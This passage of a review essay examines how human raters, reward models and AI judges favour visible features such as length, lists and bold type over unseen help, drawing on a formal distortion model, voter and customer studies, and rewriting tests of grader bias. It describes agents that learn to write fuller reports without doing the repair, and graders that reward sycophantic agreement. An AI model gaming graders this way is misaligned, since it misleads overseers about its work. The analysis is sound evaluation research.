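At $\lambda = 0.5$ the total value falls by only 5%, but the unmeasured quality falls by 37%. An experiment that scored only overall value could easily miss a large loss of invisible help, because a gain in visible help offsets most of it. The last row reproduces Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, in which the omitted attribute is at its minimum.

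Wang and Huang also define a *distortion index* for each quality, $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, which is the weight the agent gives that quality divided by the weight it deserves. Employers rarely know exactly how a performance measure responds to each kind of work, but developers can compute how a reward model's score changes with its input. Wang and Huang therefore propose calculating the index before a model is released, with experts or users supplying the true weights.

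The index is less informative than they claim. They say a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the worked example, the measured quality has an index of 1, yet its share of effort rises from 50% to 80%. If its reward weight is 0.5, its index falls to 0.75, but it still gets 69% of the effort. Because the qualities share one budget, an index is meaningful only when compared with the others. Every unmeasured quality also has the same index, $1-\lambda$, so a developer can't use it to predict which invisible benefit will suffer most.

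### Three assumptions behind the result

Proposition 1 assumes that visible and invisible work draw on one budget that always runs out. This holds in the model because more effort always improves every quality, but real jobs can be finished. If the log repair takes ten lines and the agent has room for thousands, it can repair the log and write the report too, and any $\lambda$ below 1 leaves it some reason to do both. The assumption fits best when an agent is near a limit on time, cost or length, or when it could keep searching for faults indefinitely.

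The proposition also assumes that $\lambda$ is above zero. Wang and Huang defend this by arguing that alignment training would be useless if models did not respond to evaluation. That is reasonable, but the model therefore assumes that training transmits the grader's preferences, which is the second of the three claims set out at the start. The model can't serve as evidence for that claim, and it doesn't establish whether $\lambda$ is nearer 0.1 or 0.9. At 0.1, the loss of value in the worked example is about 0.1%. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. This could underestimate $\lambda$, since training may leave habits that persist when nobody is grading.

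Finally, the model assumes that each kind of effort improves only one quality, although explaining the export bug may lead an agent to the growing log. Suppose every unit of effort on the measured quality also counts as half a unit on the unmeasured one. In the worked example, it is then ideal to put all the effort into the measured quality, for a total value of 1.707, and an agent with any $\lambda$ does so, which removes the distortion. If the spillover is a fifth of a unit, there is still a loss, but at $\lambda = 0.9$ it is 3.5%, compared with 23% without spillover. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken their result, but argue that some underinvestment remains as long as the links are imperfect. The half-unit case is an exception to that claim as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula similarly implies that employers should raise the bonus when measured and unmeasured work support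 each other.

### Does tool use make the problem worse?

Wang and Huang predict that the problem grows "without bound" as agents gain tools such as web search, databases and code execution. Each tool adds at least one quality, whether the agent used it correctly, and each pair of interacting tools adds another. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A grader that checks each tool once would cover at most 18% of the qualities with 10 tools and 2% with 100. To keep up, spending on evaluation would have to grow with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable.

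The arithmetic is correct, but the loss does not always grow as coverage falls. In the worked example at $\lambda = 0.5$, with 2 equally valuable qualities and a grader that measures one, the agent loses 5.1% of the achievable value. With 100 qualities and one still measured, it loses 0.5%. The agent underweights all the unmeasured qualities by the same factor, so when almost everything is unmeasured, it spreads its effort almost evenly again. With many qualities, the loss peaks at 5.7% when the grader measures a third of them, then shrinks toward zero as coverage does. The loss would keep growing as coverage falls only at $\lambda = 1$, which the model excludes. Proposition 1 establishes that there is a loss at any incomplete coverage, but Wang and Huang treat it as proof that the loss rises as coverage falls.

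Wang and Huang's way of counting coverage is also questionable, because it assumes that a single score measures just one dimension, however complex the grader. They use this assumption to answer the objection that a grader can judge the final result as a whole, without checking every pair of tools. But a single score can depend on many qualities at once, as it does in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and in the weighted sum that their own agent maximises. For example, a test that runs the shop's server for a simulated month returns one number, which drops if any combination of tools causes a crash. If a single score equalled true value, optimising it would cause no distortion.

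More tools may make invisible help harder to reward, since they let an agent do more that the rater cannot see. Wang and Huang propose testing this directly by giving the same base model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation ignores, but their paper reports no experiments.

### Voters and disaster spending

Elections are a large natural example of people rewarding some kinds of help and not others. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election.

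Voters rewarded disaster relief. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in vote share, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

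Healy and Malhotra's own tests complicate the idea that voters reward visible help over invisible help. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Collective relief, which includes clearing debris, earned no votes even though people can plainly see it. Larger preparedness projects did no better than small ones, and projects that a president started and finished within one term did no better than others. Voters may simply prefer to receive money themselves. Healy and Malhotra could not properly separate this explanation from visibility, because they could not measure media coverage and almost no preparedness money went to individuals.

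Two further findings suggest that voters can value prevention. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the president's party gained 1.9 points more in participating counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research from 2022 that found more public interest in preparedness funding than earlier work had suggested or legislators typically assume.

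Between the 1988 and 2000 election cycles, spending on relief, which is visible help, rose from $5.00 to $34.50 per person, while spending on preparedness, which is invisible, rose only from $1.41 to $1.59. Preparedness spending fell to $0.53 in the next cycle, excluding grants to firefighters, but Healy and Malhotra link that fall to a new focus on terrorism. These totals can't show whether preparedness spending would have grown much faster if it had won votes.

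For AI training, the study mainly supports the idea that human judges may give no credit for large, real benefits. Voters live with the results for years, which should make them more likely than raters to notice prevention. But they cast one vote on everything a government has done, while a rater judges a single output and may have instructions to look for specific things. Politicians can also work out what wins votes and plan around it, whereas training needs no such planning.

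### Customers who watch the work

Experiments with customers more cleanly isolate the effect of showing work. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built a mock travel website and had people search for the same flight. While they waited, some saw only a progress bar, and others also saw a running list of the airlines the site was searching. Both groups got identical results, but those who saw the list rated the site's value higher, at 5.36 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.96.

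In another experiment, people used two sites that gave the same results, one instantly and one after a wait, and then chose between them. When the slower site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, these figures were 42% and 23%. A further experiment tested whether people were just using the list of searched sites as information about how much work the service did. Some participants saw the full list before the wait instead of during it. Compared with participants who watched the search, they believed that the service had searched more sites (53 against 28) but valued it less (4.49 against 5.13). Buell and Norton's explanation is that watching effort makes people grateful, which raises their opinion of the service.

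They then had the site search either 3 sites or 36, and participants noticed the difference. Showing the work raised perceived value from 4.46 to 4.89, but the amount of work had no significant effect. The best flight was the same in every condition and the extra searching brought the customer little of use, so it would be unfair to call this a failure to reward real effort.

These experiments are more direct evidence than the election data that graders reward visibility, because the result stayed the same and only the display changed. A coding agent's account of its tests and searches might also raise its score by making raters grateful, apart from any information it gives them. But the participants were customers reporting how they felt about a service. Raters who compare two pieces of code under written instructions may react differently, and there is no obvious reason to expect gratitude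 from an AI judge. The experiments also didn't train the website on the ratings, so they can't show how training on such scores affects unseen work.

Visibility can even increase the total effort that human workers make. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found that employees who could see their customers felt more appreciated and were more willing to exert themselves. A theoretical model that fixes total effort rules this out. Fixed effort may still be the better assumption for language models, because the employees' extra effort came from satisfaction with their work.

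## Studies of what human raters reward

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, covers people who rated AI answers, whereas voters and travel-site customers are only stand-ins for them. Its participants, crowdworkers born in 75 countries, first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them, from 0 to 100. Each then held up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

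Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare what people say they want with what they reward. They analyzed 29,347 answers from 21 models, with ratings from 1,396 people, and measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven features stand in for qualities in the survey, as closeness in meaning to the prompt does for "helpful and relevant". The other five, such as length, don't correspond to anything in the survey. They estimated how much the rating changes with one feature when the other eleven stay the same. They compared only answers to the same prompt, and adjusted for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen.

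The table gives six of their estimates. Each is the change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between answers to the same prompt.

| Feature of the answer | Matching quality in the survey | Average stated importance | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | None | – | +5.56 |
| Closeness to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | None | – | −2.14 |
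| Lists and headings | None | – | +1.93 |
| Coherence (few defects such as repetition) | Well written and coherent | 86.8 | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safe | 80.5 | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest link with ratings, although it was not in the survey. People may still have followed their stated priorities, since the five features outside the survey explained only slightly more of the variation in ratings than the seven stand-ins did (3.6 percentage points against 3.1). Some of the stand-ins are also crude. For example, people did not perceive answers with more cautionary phrases as safer, so the near-zero figure in the last row is poor evidence about how much they value safety.

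Stated priorities did predict ratings when Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of each model. People who said they cared more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong in it. People therefore seem to reward the qualities they say they want, as far as they can perceive them.

Length may affect that perception. After each conversation, participants judged their favourite answer on the qualities from the survey, and they perceived longer answers as more "factual and informative". The correlation was weak, at 0.09 for length relative to the alternative answers and 0.16 for the answer's own length, but no other feature correlated more strongly with perceived factuality. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of facts per word, had almost no correlation (0.01). The perception is probably partly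 accurate, since longer answers usually contain more information, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether the longer answers were also more correct.

These figures are correlations, and they come from short answers by old models, with a median length of 57 words. Lengthening an answer from 30 words to 60 often adds something useful, but adding a tenth paragraph may not, so the figures are a poor guide to how raters today would treat a coding agent's full-page report.

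### Other datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that raters reward without choosing them in advance. They trained a small neural network to represent the difference between two answers as a combination of a few recurring features, then had a language model describe each feature. They analyzed seven datasets, controlling for length and excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. On Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares answers from anonymous models, using headings, lists and bold type was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a win rate 48 points lower.

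Not everyone shares these tastes. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists. In PRISM, the weight participants put on length varied enough that about 9% of them would favour shorter answers, assuming the weights follow a bell curve. The average preference also differs between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes one in which the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words.

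Such differences arise partly because researchers can detect a preference in a dataset only if the two answers differ in the relevant way. When both are about equally long, raters' choices provide little evidence of how they value length. The same limit applies to invisible help. If neither of two coding agents repairs the web shop's log, researchers cannot learn from comparing their sessions how much a rater would have valued the repair.

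Refusals are a more complicated case because a rater can easily see the refusal but not the harm it prevents, which might have affected someone outside the conversation. On Arena, refusing was associated with a win rate 31 points lower, the largest effect there. Movva and colleagues found that in the examples with the strongest refusals, the models had correctly declined toxic requests, while voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. But in HH-RLHF, an earlier dataset from Anthropic, complying with violent or illegal requests was associated with a win rate 14 points lower.

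Datasets also differ on whether raters prefer warnings. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism won more often, by 12 points, whereas Reddit users preferred answers that stressed harms and drawbacks. Developers may therefore be able to get feedback that rewards warnings by choosing different raters or a different setting.

### How raters read and decide

Raters also miss some of the help in an answer because they do not read all of it. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers so that raters had to move the mouse over a passage to read it. Three people judged each pair. Raters rarely skipped words near the start of an answer, but skipped more and more toward the end. On average they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. They reread something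 in 54% of trials, most often the answer they ended up choosing.

A useful warning in the last paragraph can therefore be invisible help, even though the rater could have read it. The answers in this experiment averaged about 135 words, much shorter than a coding agent's report and the code it changed. However, the blurring slows people down, which may have encouraged some of the skipping.

De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who disagreed had read about as much of the text (57% of the words) as pairs who agreed (58%), and they infer that skimming does not necessarily make ratings worse. This is a weak test, because two raters who both skip the last paragraph can agree on a rating that ignores it. Agreement was also low, with two raters choosing the same answer 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

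A rater who stops reading early can still see how long an answer is and whether it has headings. These features could matter even more if the rater has no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, as psychologists have long found in surveys and choice experiments. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this person saw the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

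Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items that the same person had rated in PRISM, and in 20% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. They concluded that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had constructed a preference in 32%. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, these percentages can't be applied to ratings in general. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

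Inconsistent ratings do not by themselves favour visible help. A rater who chooses at random picks each answer half the time, which weakens the training signal for every quality equally. A bias toward visible help requires the same kinds of feature to stand out repeatedly. Length and headings are plausible candidates because raters notice them before they start reading, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not test which features raters had relied on.

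### Errors and omissions that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in AI answers and another group give each answer an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers agreed far more about which answers were refusals than about which contained factual errors, so the penalties partly follow how easy a fault is to see. A refusal also leaves the user without an answer, which may justify a large penalty.

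Hosking and colleagues then instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and themselves checked a sample of the answers. Crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in general, and more of them when the wording was assertive. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less. The benefit was the absence of false statements, but crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more errors.

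Later work finds that raters' preference for confidence depends on the setting. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model label 10,000 Arena comparisons from 2024. On their scale, 0 means a trait is unrelated to people's choices and 1 is the maximum. Voters favoured confident statements (0.10) and answers the AI model considered more factually correct (0.11), and slightly disfavoured admissions of uncertainty or limits (−0.05). Movva and colleagues found that a definite, unqualified answer raised the win rate by 8 points on Reddit, but asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8 points in PRISM, which has many conversations about controversial topics.

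Those two analyses measure whether people like confidence, but not whether it hides errors. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* describes an experiment closer to the second question. People answered correctly 40% of the time after confident wrong advice from an AI and 45% of the time after hesitant wrong advice, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the participants were using the advice rather than rating it. Hosking and colleagues' result is still the more direct evidence, though it comes from 2023 models.

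People also miss information that an answer should have contained. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages with planted faults. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, but they did no better with planted errors, which were in plain view.

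A physician can find a harmful omission in a message by comparing it with the patient's record. Giving credit for a good omission is harder, because no record shows what a writer rightly left out.

Raters can read the whole of an emotionally supportive answer and still overlook what it does. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) generated about 9,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Chi and colleagues distinguished soothing the person, reframing the situation by offering another way to see it, and endorsing the person's own account of what happened or who was to blame. AI judges, whose scores agreed substantially with those of clinically trained annotators, rated the model as more soothing in both roles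 than without special instructions. As a friend it also endorsed more and reframed less, and as a therapist it did the opposite.

The researchers then asked 94 American adults to read one post each and judge its three answers. Both trained annotators had marked the same endorsing behaviour in 30 instances, and a majority of lay raters detected it in 18 (60%). Lay raters detected 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the three versions nearly equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

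The reframing result is more relevant to invisible help, because a new perspective may benefit someone long after the conversation, and lay raters overlooked a third of the cases. Chi and colleagues think helpfulness scores did not reflect the differences between versions because warm language can hide endorsement, and because the scores measure how support feels more than what it contains. But a rater might also notice an endorsement and approve of it, sometimes rightly, as when others have treated the person unfairly. Across all answers, the friend and the therapist also differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so even perceptive raters might have given them similar average scores.

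The trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Chi and colleagues did not measure how such support affected the people who received it. They provide good evidence that lay raters overlook behaviour that specialists can identify, but much weaker evidence that this leads raters to favour answers that help people less.

### Liking a feature or using it as a clue

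Raters might reward a visible feature because they like it. Headings make a text easier to scan, and a long answer can feel generous. Or they might use the feature as a clue to a quality that they can't easily check, such as accuracy. A simple formula separates the two:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[q \mid v, e\right] + a\,v$$

Here $v$ is the visible feature, $q$ is the value of everything else about the answer, $e$ is whatever else the rater has found out, and $a$ is how much the rater likes the feature. The first term is the rater's best guess at $q$. If the rater can check everything, then $e$ determines $q$ and $v$ no longer affects the guess, though any liking for the feature remains.

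On this account, raters who can check more should rely less on length. Findeis and colleagues analysed a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts had judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers. On the same scale as before, the preference for wordier answers was 0.37 in both sets of non-expert choices, and 0.30 and 0.32 in the two expert sets. The drop fits the clue explanation, but most of the preference remained. The experts may have liked detail or lacked the time to check, or the wordier answers may have been better.

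Raters also seem to give better feedback when they have better tools for checking answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models improved more when raters could use search engines and AI models than when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. Raters without tools may have relied on surface clues, but the comparison measured the accuracy of the resulting reward models, not which features the raters relied on.

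Raters in PRISM seem to use length as a clue to factuality, but the link between the two could also arise because raters like long answers. Hosking and colleagues showed some crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The answer was irrelevant but no less factual, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it, probably because they had a low opinion of the answer overall. Raters who like a long answer may overrate its accuracy in the same way.

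Other evidence suggests that people like length and visible effort for their own sake. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. If length were only a clue to accuracy, it should have been just as useful to them. (People who asked for longer answers may have wanted more information, though, rather than length itself.) Customers of the mock travel website likewise responded more to watching the search than to how much searching they believed the site had done. Both motives probably play a part, but these studies can't establish how much each contributes.

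Raters can reasonably rely on a clue if it tends to accompany quality in the answers they are comparing and if checking directly would take too much effort. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, assertive wording was a bad clue because it made errors harder to notice without making them rarer. Complex wording was a better clue because the researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in more complex answers. But the crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more, and their estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity.

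Length can indicate quality when a question needs a detailed answer. Raters in PRISM gave it more weight when the prompt was longer, which makes sense if longer questions tend to need fuller answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of reducing reward models' reliance on length made the models less accurate overall. Both methods also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. This suggests that length helps indicate quality, but the argument is partly circular, because the experiments measured accuracy by agreement with annotators who may themselves have overvalued length.

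Rewarding fuller reports can also reward some invisible help, if the agents that repair the web shop's log also tend to write fuller reports. But training can also produce agents that write fuller reports without repairing the log, because it rewards the report either way.

Suppose an agent repairs the export button and writes a full-page report in half of its sessions. The repair is sound in 80% of the sessions with a report and 60% of those without. If a sound repair is worth 10 and a bad one 0, a rater who can't test the code should value a session at 8 with a report and 6 without, and both estimates are correct on average. Now suppose training teaches the agent to write a report every time but leaves its repairs unchanged. The repairs are still sound in 70% of sessions, so the average value is 7, but a rater who keeps using the old estimates values every session at 8. If the rater notices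 and lowers the estimate to 7, it becomes accurate on average again, but the report no longer helps the rater tell a sound repair from a bad one.

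## Tests of what reward models and AI judges reward

Human raters supply the original comparisons, but reward models and AI judges produce many of the scores used in training. Researchers can test these graders more strictly than they can test people, because a program can score thousands of nearly identical answers, while a person would tire or notice the pattern.

### Correlations and rewrites

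The simplest test is to score a large set of answers and check whether the longer ones score higher. It takes little effort to run, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to every answer to "What is the capital of France?" and 4 points to every answer to a request for a tax guide. The guides are longer, so score and length correlate strongly across the whole set, even though a longer answer never scores higher than a shorter answer to the same question.

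A rewriting test changes only the presentation of an answer and asks for a new verdict. For the web shop, a judge could see the same repair of the export button once with a two-line note and once with a full-page report. Researchers summarise such tests in two ways. A signed bias score subtracts the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one, so it runs from −1 to +1 and an indifferent judge gets 0. A reversal rate counts changed verdicts:

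$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the rewrite and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the rewrite}}$$

A judge that changes its verdicts at random gets a signed score near 0 but can have a high reversal rate. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-5-mini reversed 42% to 46% of its preferences between two summaries when the researchers swapped the summaries' order and did not allow ties, and 31% to 37% when they allowed ties. A reversal rate for length or formatting is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the judge would have changed its verdict anyway.

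### Length in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on five reward models. Four are recent, and their developers chose the training data to eliminate any preference for longer answers. The fifth, built on the older language model DeBERTa, had no such correction.

The correlations in the table below come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers safety, reasoning and chat. For the rewriting test, the researchers collected a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct solution (171 words on average) to each of several school maths problems. They had a language model lengthen the correct solution to about 477 words. A grader that judges by correctness should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often before and after lengthening.

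| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Chooses the concise correct solution over the wrong one | Chooses the wordy correct solution over the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of about the same length, but it usually chose the correct solution when it was much longer. The four newer models favored shorter solutions instead. When the correct solution was padded, AllenAI's model chose the wrong one 44% of the time, up from 19%. Fein and colleagues conclude that trying to remove a bias toward length can introduce a bias against it.

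All four of the newer models show a positive correlation between score and length in RewardBench 2, even though they penalize wordiness in the controlled test. The correlation doesn't show that they reward wordiness, because the longer answers may be better, or may belong to prompts on which most answers score well.

Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation among 64 answers to the same prompt, where differences between prompts cannot interfere. It averaged only 0.10 in size across the five reward models. This figure is more relevant to training. In the formula for the penalised optimum, adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so only differences within a prompt affect what the policy learns. (Answers sampled for one prompt probably also vary less in length than answers across a whole benchmark, which would lower the correlation.)

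Reward models also still tend to penalise expressions of uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models chose it over a wrong answer about 23 percentage points less often. On multiple-choice maths questions, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the confident version at most 6% of the time, even though a reader who saw the hedge might check the answer and avoid a mistake. AllenAI's model was an exception on a set of general-knowledge questions, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

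All five models also rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers took questions the models had judged correctly and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and AllenAI's recent model (58%) did only slightly better than DeBERTa. The researchers also found smaller biases related to the position of the correct option in a list and to wording typical of particular language models.

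### Bold text, lists, emojis and links

Formatting isolates visibility better than length does, because it can change how an answer looks without changing its words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took answers that contained a formatting feature, removed it, and had several graders compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. A grader with no preference for formatting would choose the formatted version half the time, counting ties as half a win.

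| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic (AI judge) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

These graders all favour bold text, but only some favour emojis, which are at least as conspicuous. A general preference for conspicuous features would not produce that pattern. Zhang and colleagues trace FsfairX's preferences to its training data, in which bold text was more common in the preferred answers (2.4% against 1.7%) and emojis were slightly less common (0.5% against 0.6%).

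Such small differences in the data can produce a win rate of 95% because a reward model always gives the same score to the same text. If bold type adds a hundredth of a point and nothing else differs, the bold version wins every time. The win rates therefore measure how consistently a grader favours a feature, not how much real quality the feature can outweigh.

Zhang and colleagues also removed every example with the feature in question from the training data, added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had it, and trained reward models on the result. When these pairs amounted to 0.7% of the original data, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 88% for bold text and from 51% to 77.5% for lists. A developer could introduce a strong preference this way without noticing it in the dataset.

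*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested on a small scale whether five AI judges prefer formatted text when the content is the same. Each judge compared pairs of answers, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a signed bias score of +0.76 in favour of markdown, which without ties would mean choosing it 88% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3 +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at +0.10. A preference for markdown is not necessarily a bias, since a reader might reasonably prefer formatted text too.

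Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the AI judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of those pairs, and GPT-4o preferred it in 53%. Two annotators are too few to establish what readers generally like, but the difference is large. It is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' comparison of existing datasets, in which both people and GPT-4 favoured bold text and lists, GPT-4 usually more strongly. An AI judge that replaces a human rater may therefore exaggerate the rater's mild preference for formatting.

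### How often presentation reverses a verdict

A test can show whether appearance outweighs quality by comparing a better answer with one that only looks better. *Auditing the Judge*, a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for biases in cases where people and AI judges disagree. It then takes cases where they agree, rewrites the answers to add a suspected feature, and counts how often the judge changes its verdict. Because the suspected features come from disagreements with people, this method is less likely than a fixed list of biases to flag a preference that people share.

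According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the November 2026 version of the study used 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. The averages were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. EconoTimes' subtitle gives 28.6% as the average over all five features, but that average is about 16%. List rewrites reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts, and changing only the length reversed 36.6% in a separate test.

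Random changes in verdicts probably explain only a small part of the effect of lists. They should affect every kind of rewrite, yet the narrative rewrites reversed fewer than 8% of verdicts. The word "comprehensive" raises a more serious doubt, because a rewrite that turns prose into a comprehensive list may also add items that a reader would want.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests several judges newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, along with some of the reward models that Fein and colleagues examined. It starts from pairs of answers that people have compared. For the length test, a language model shortens the better answer and lengthens the worse one. For the formatting test, the model strips attractive formatting from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes.

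| Grader | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B (reward model) | 38.2% | 35.2% |

The newer judges were much steadier than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but presentation still reversed more than a tenth of their correct verdicts. o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had opposite weaknesses, so resistance to one bias does not guarantee resistance to another. Judges trained specifically for evaluation often did worse than general models. Length reversed 73.8% of the correct verdicts of one such judge, Auto-J-13B. In October 2026, Google's guidance still warned developers that AI judges can favour longer answers and give undue weight to formatting (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges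 are biased & unreliable*).

AllenAI's reward model was tested in both this study and Fein and colleagues', with opposite results on length. Here it often switches from the better answer to a longer one, while in the maths test it switched away from the correct answer because that answer was longer. The tasks differ, and extra words are more likely to improve an answer to a general request than a maths solution that already shows its steps. The model therefore can't be described simply as "biased toward length".

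### When a longer answer contains more

A reward model or AI judge that favours longer answers may, like a human rater, be responding to their extra content. A correlation between score and length cannot rule this out, even among answers to the same prompt. Controlling for other features helps to some extent. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) labelled answers for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and estimated how much each added to a reward model's score with the prompt and other features held constant. Eloquence added 0.81 points and harmlessness 2.09. But a quality that was unlabelled or poorly labelled could still account for part of an estimate.

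The same study found that training on human comparisons can weaken a reward model's preference for style. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained on the main set of human comparisons, gave 1.40 points for eloquence.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval was an early attempt to account for length in a public ranking. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed set of reference answers. In nearly 170,000 of these comparisons collected by Zhang and colleagues, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the others 239. According to *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), the researchers who documented the judge's strong preference for longer answers also introduced the length-controlled version. This version uses a statistical model to estimate what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. The adjustment made it harder to climb the ranking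 by padding answers, but it can't establish why longer answers won. If a model's answers are longer because they cover more of what people asked for, the adjustment may remove some of the credit the model deserves.

Rewriting tests can better distinguish a preference for length from a preference for content, provided that the rewrite adds words without adding value. Soumik built two sets of answer pairs for this purpose. In 50 expansion pairs, a language model made an answer about 2.8 times longer without adding new facts. In 25 truncation pairs, he cut a full answer to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer version contained more content. A judge that favors length alone should choose the longer version in both sets, whereas a judge that responds to content should choose it only in the truncation pairs.

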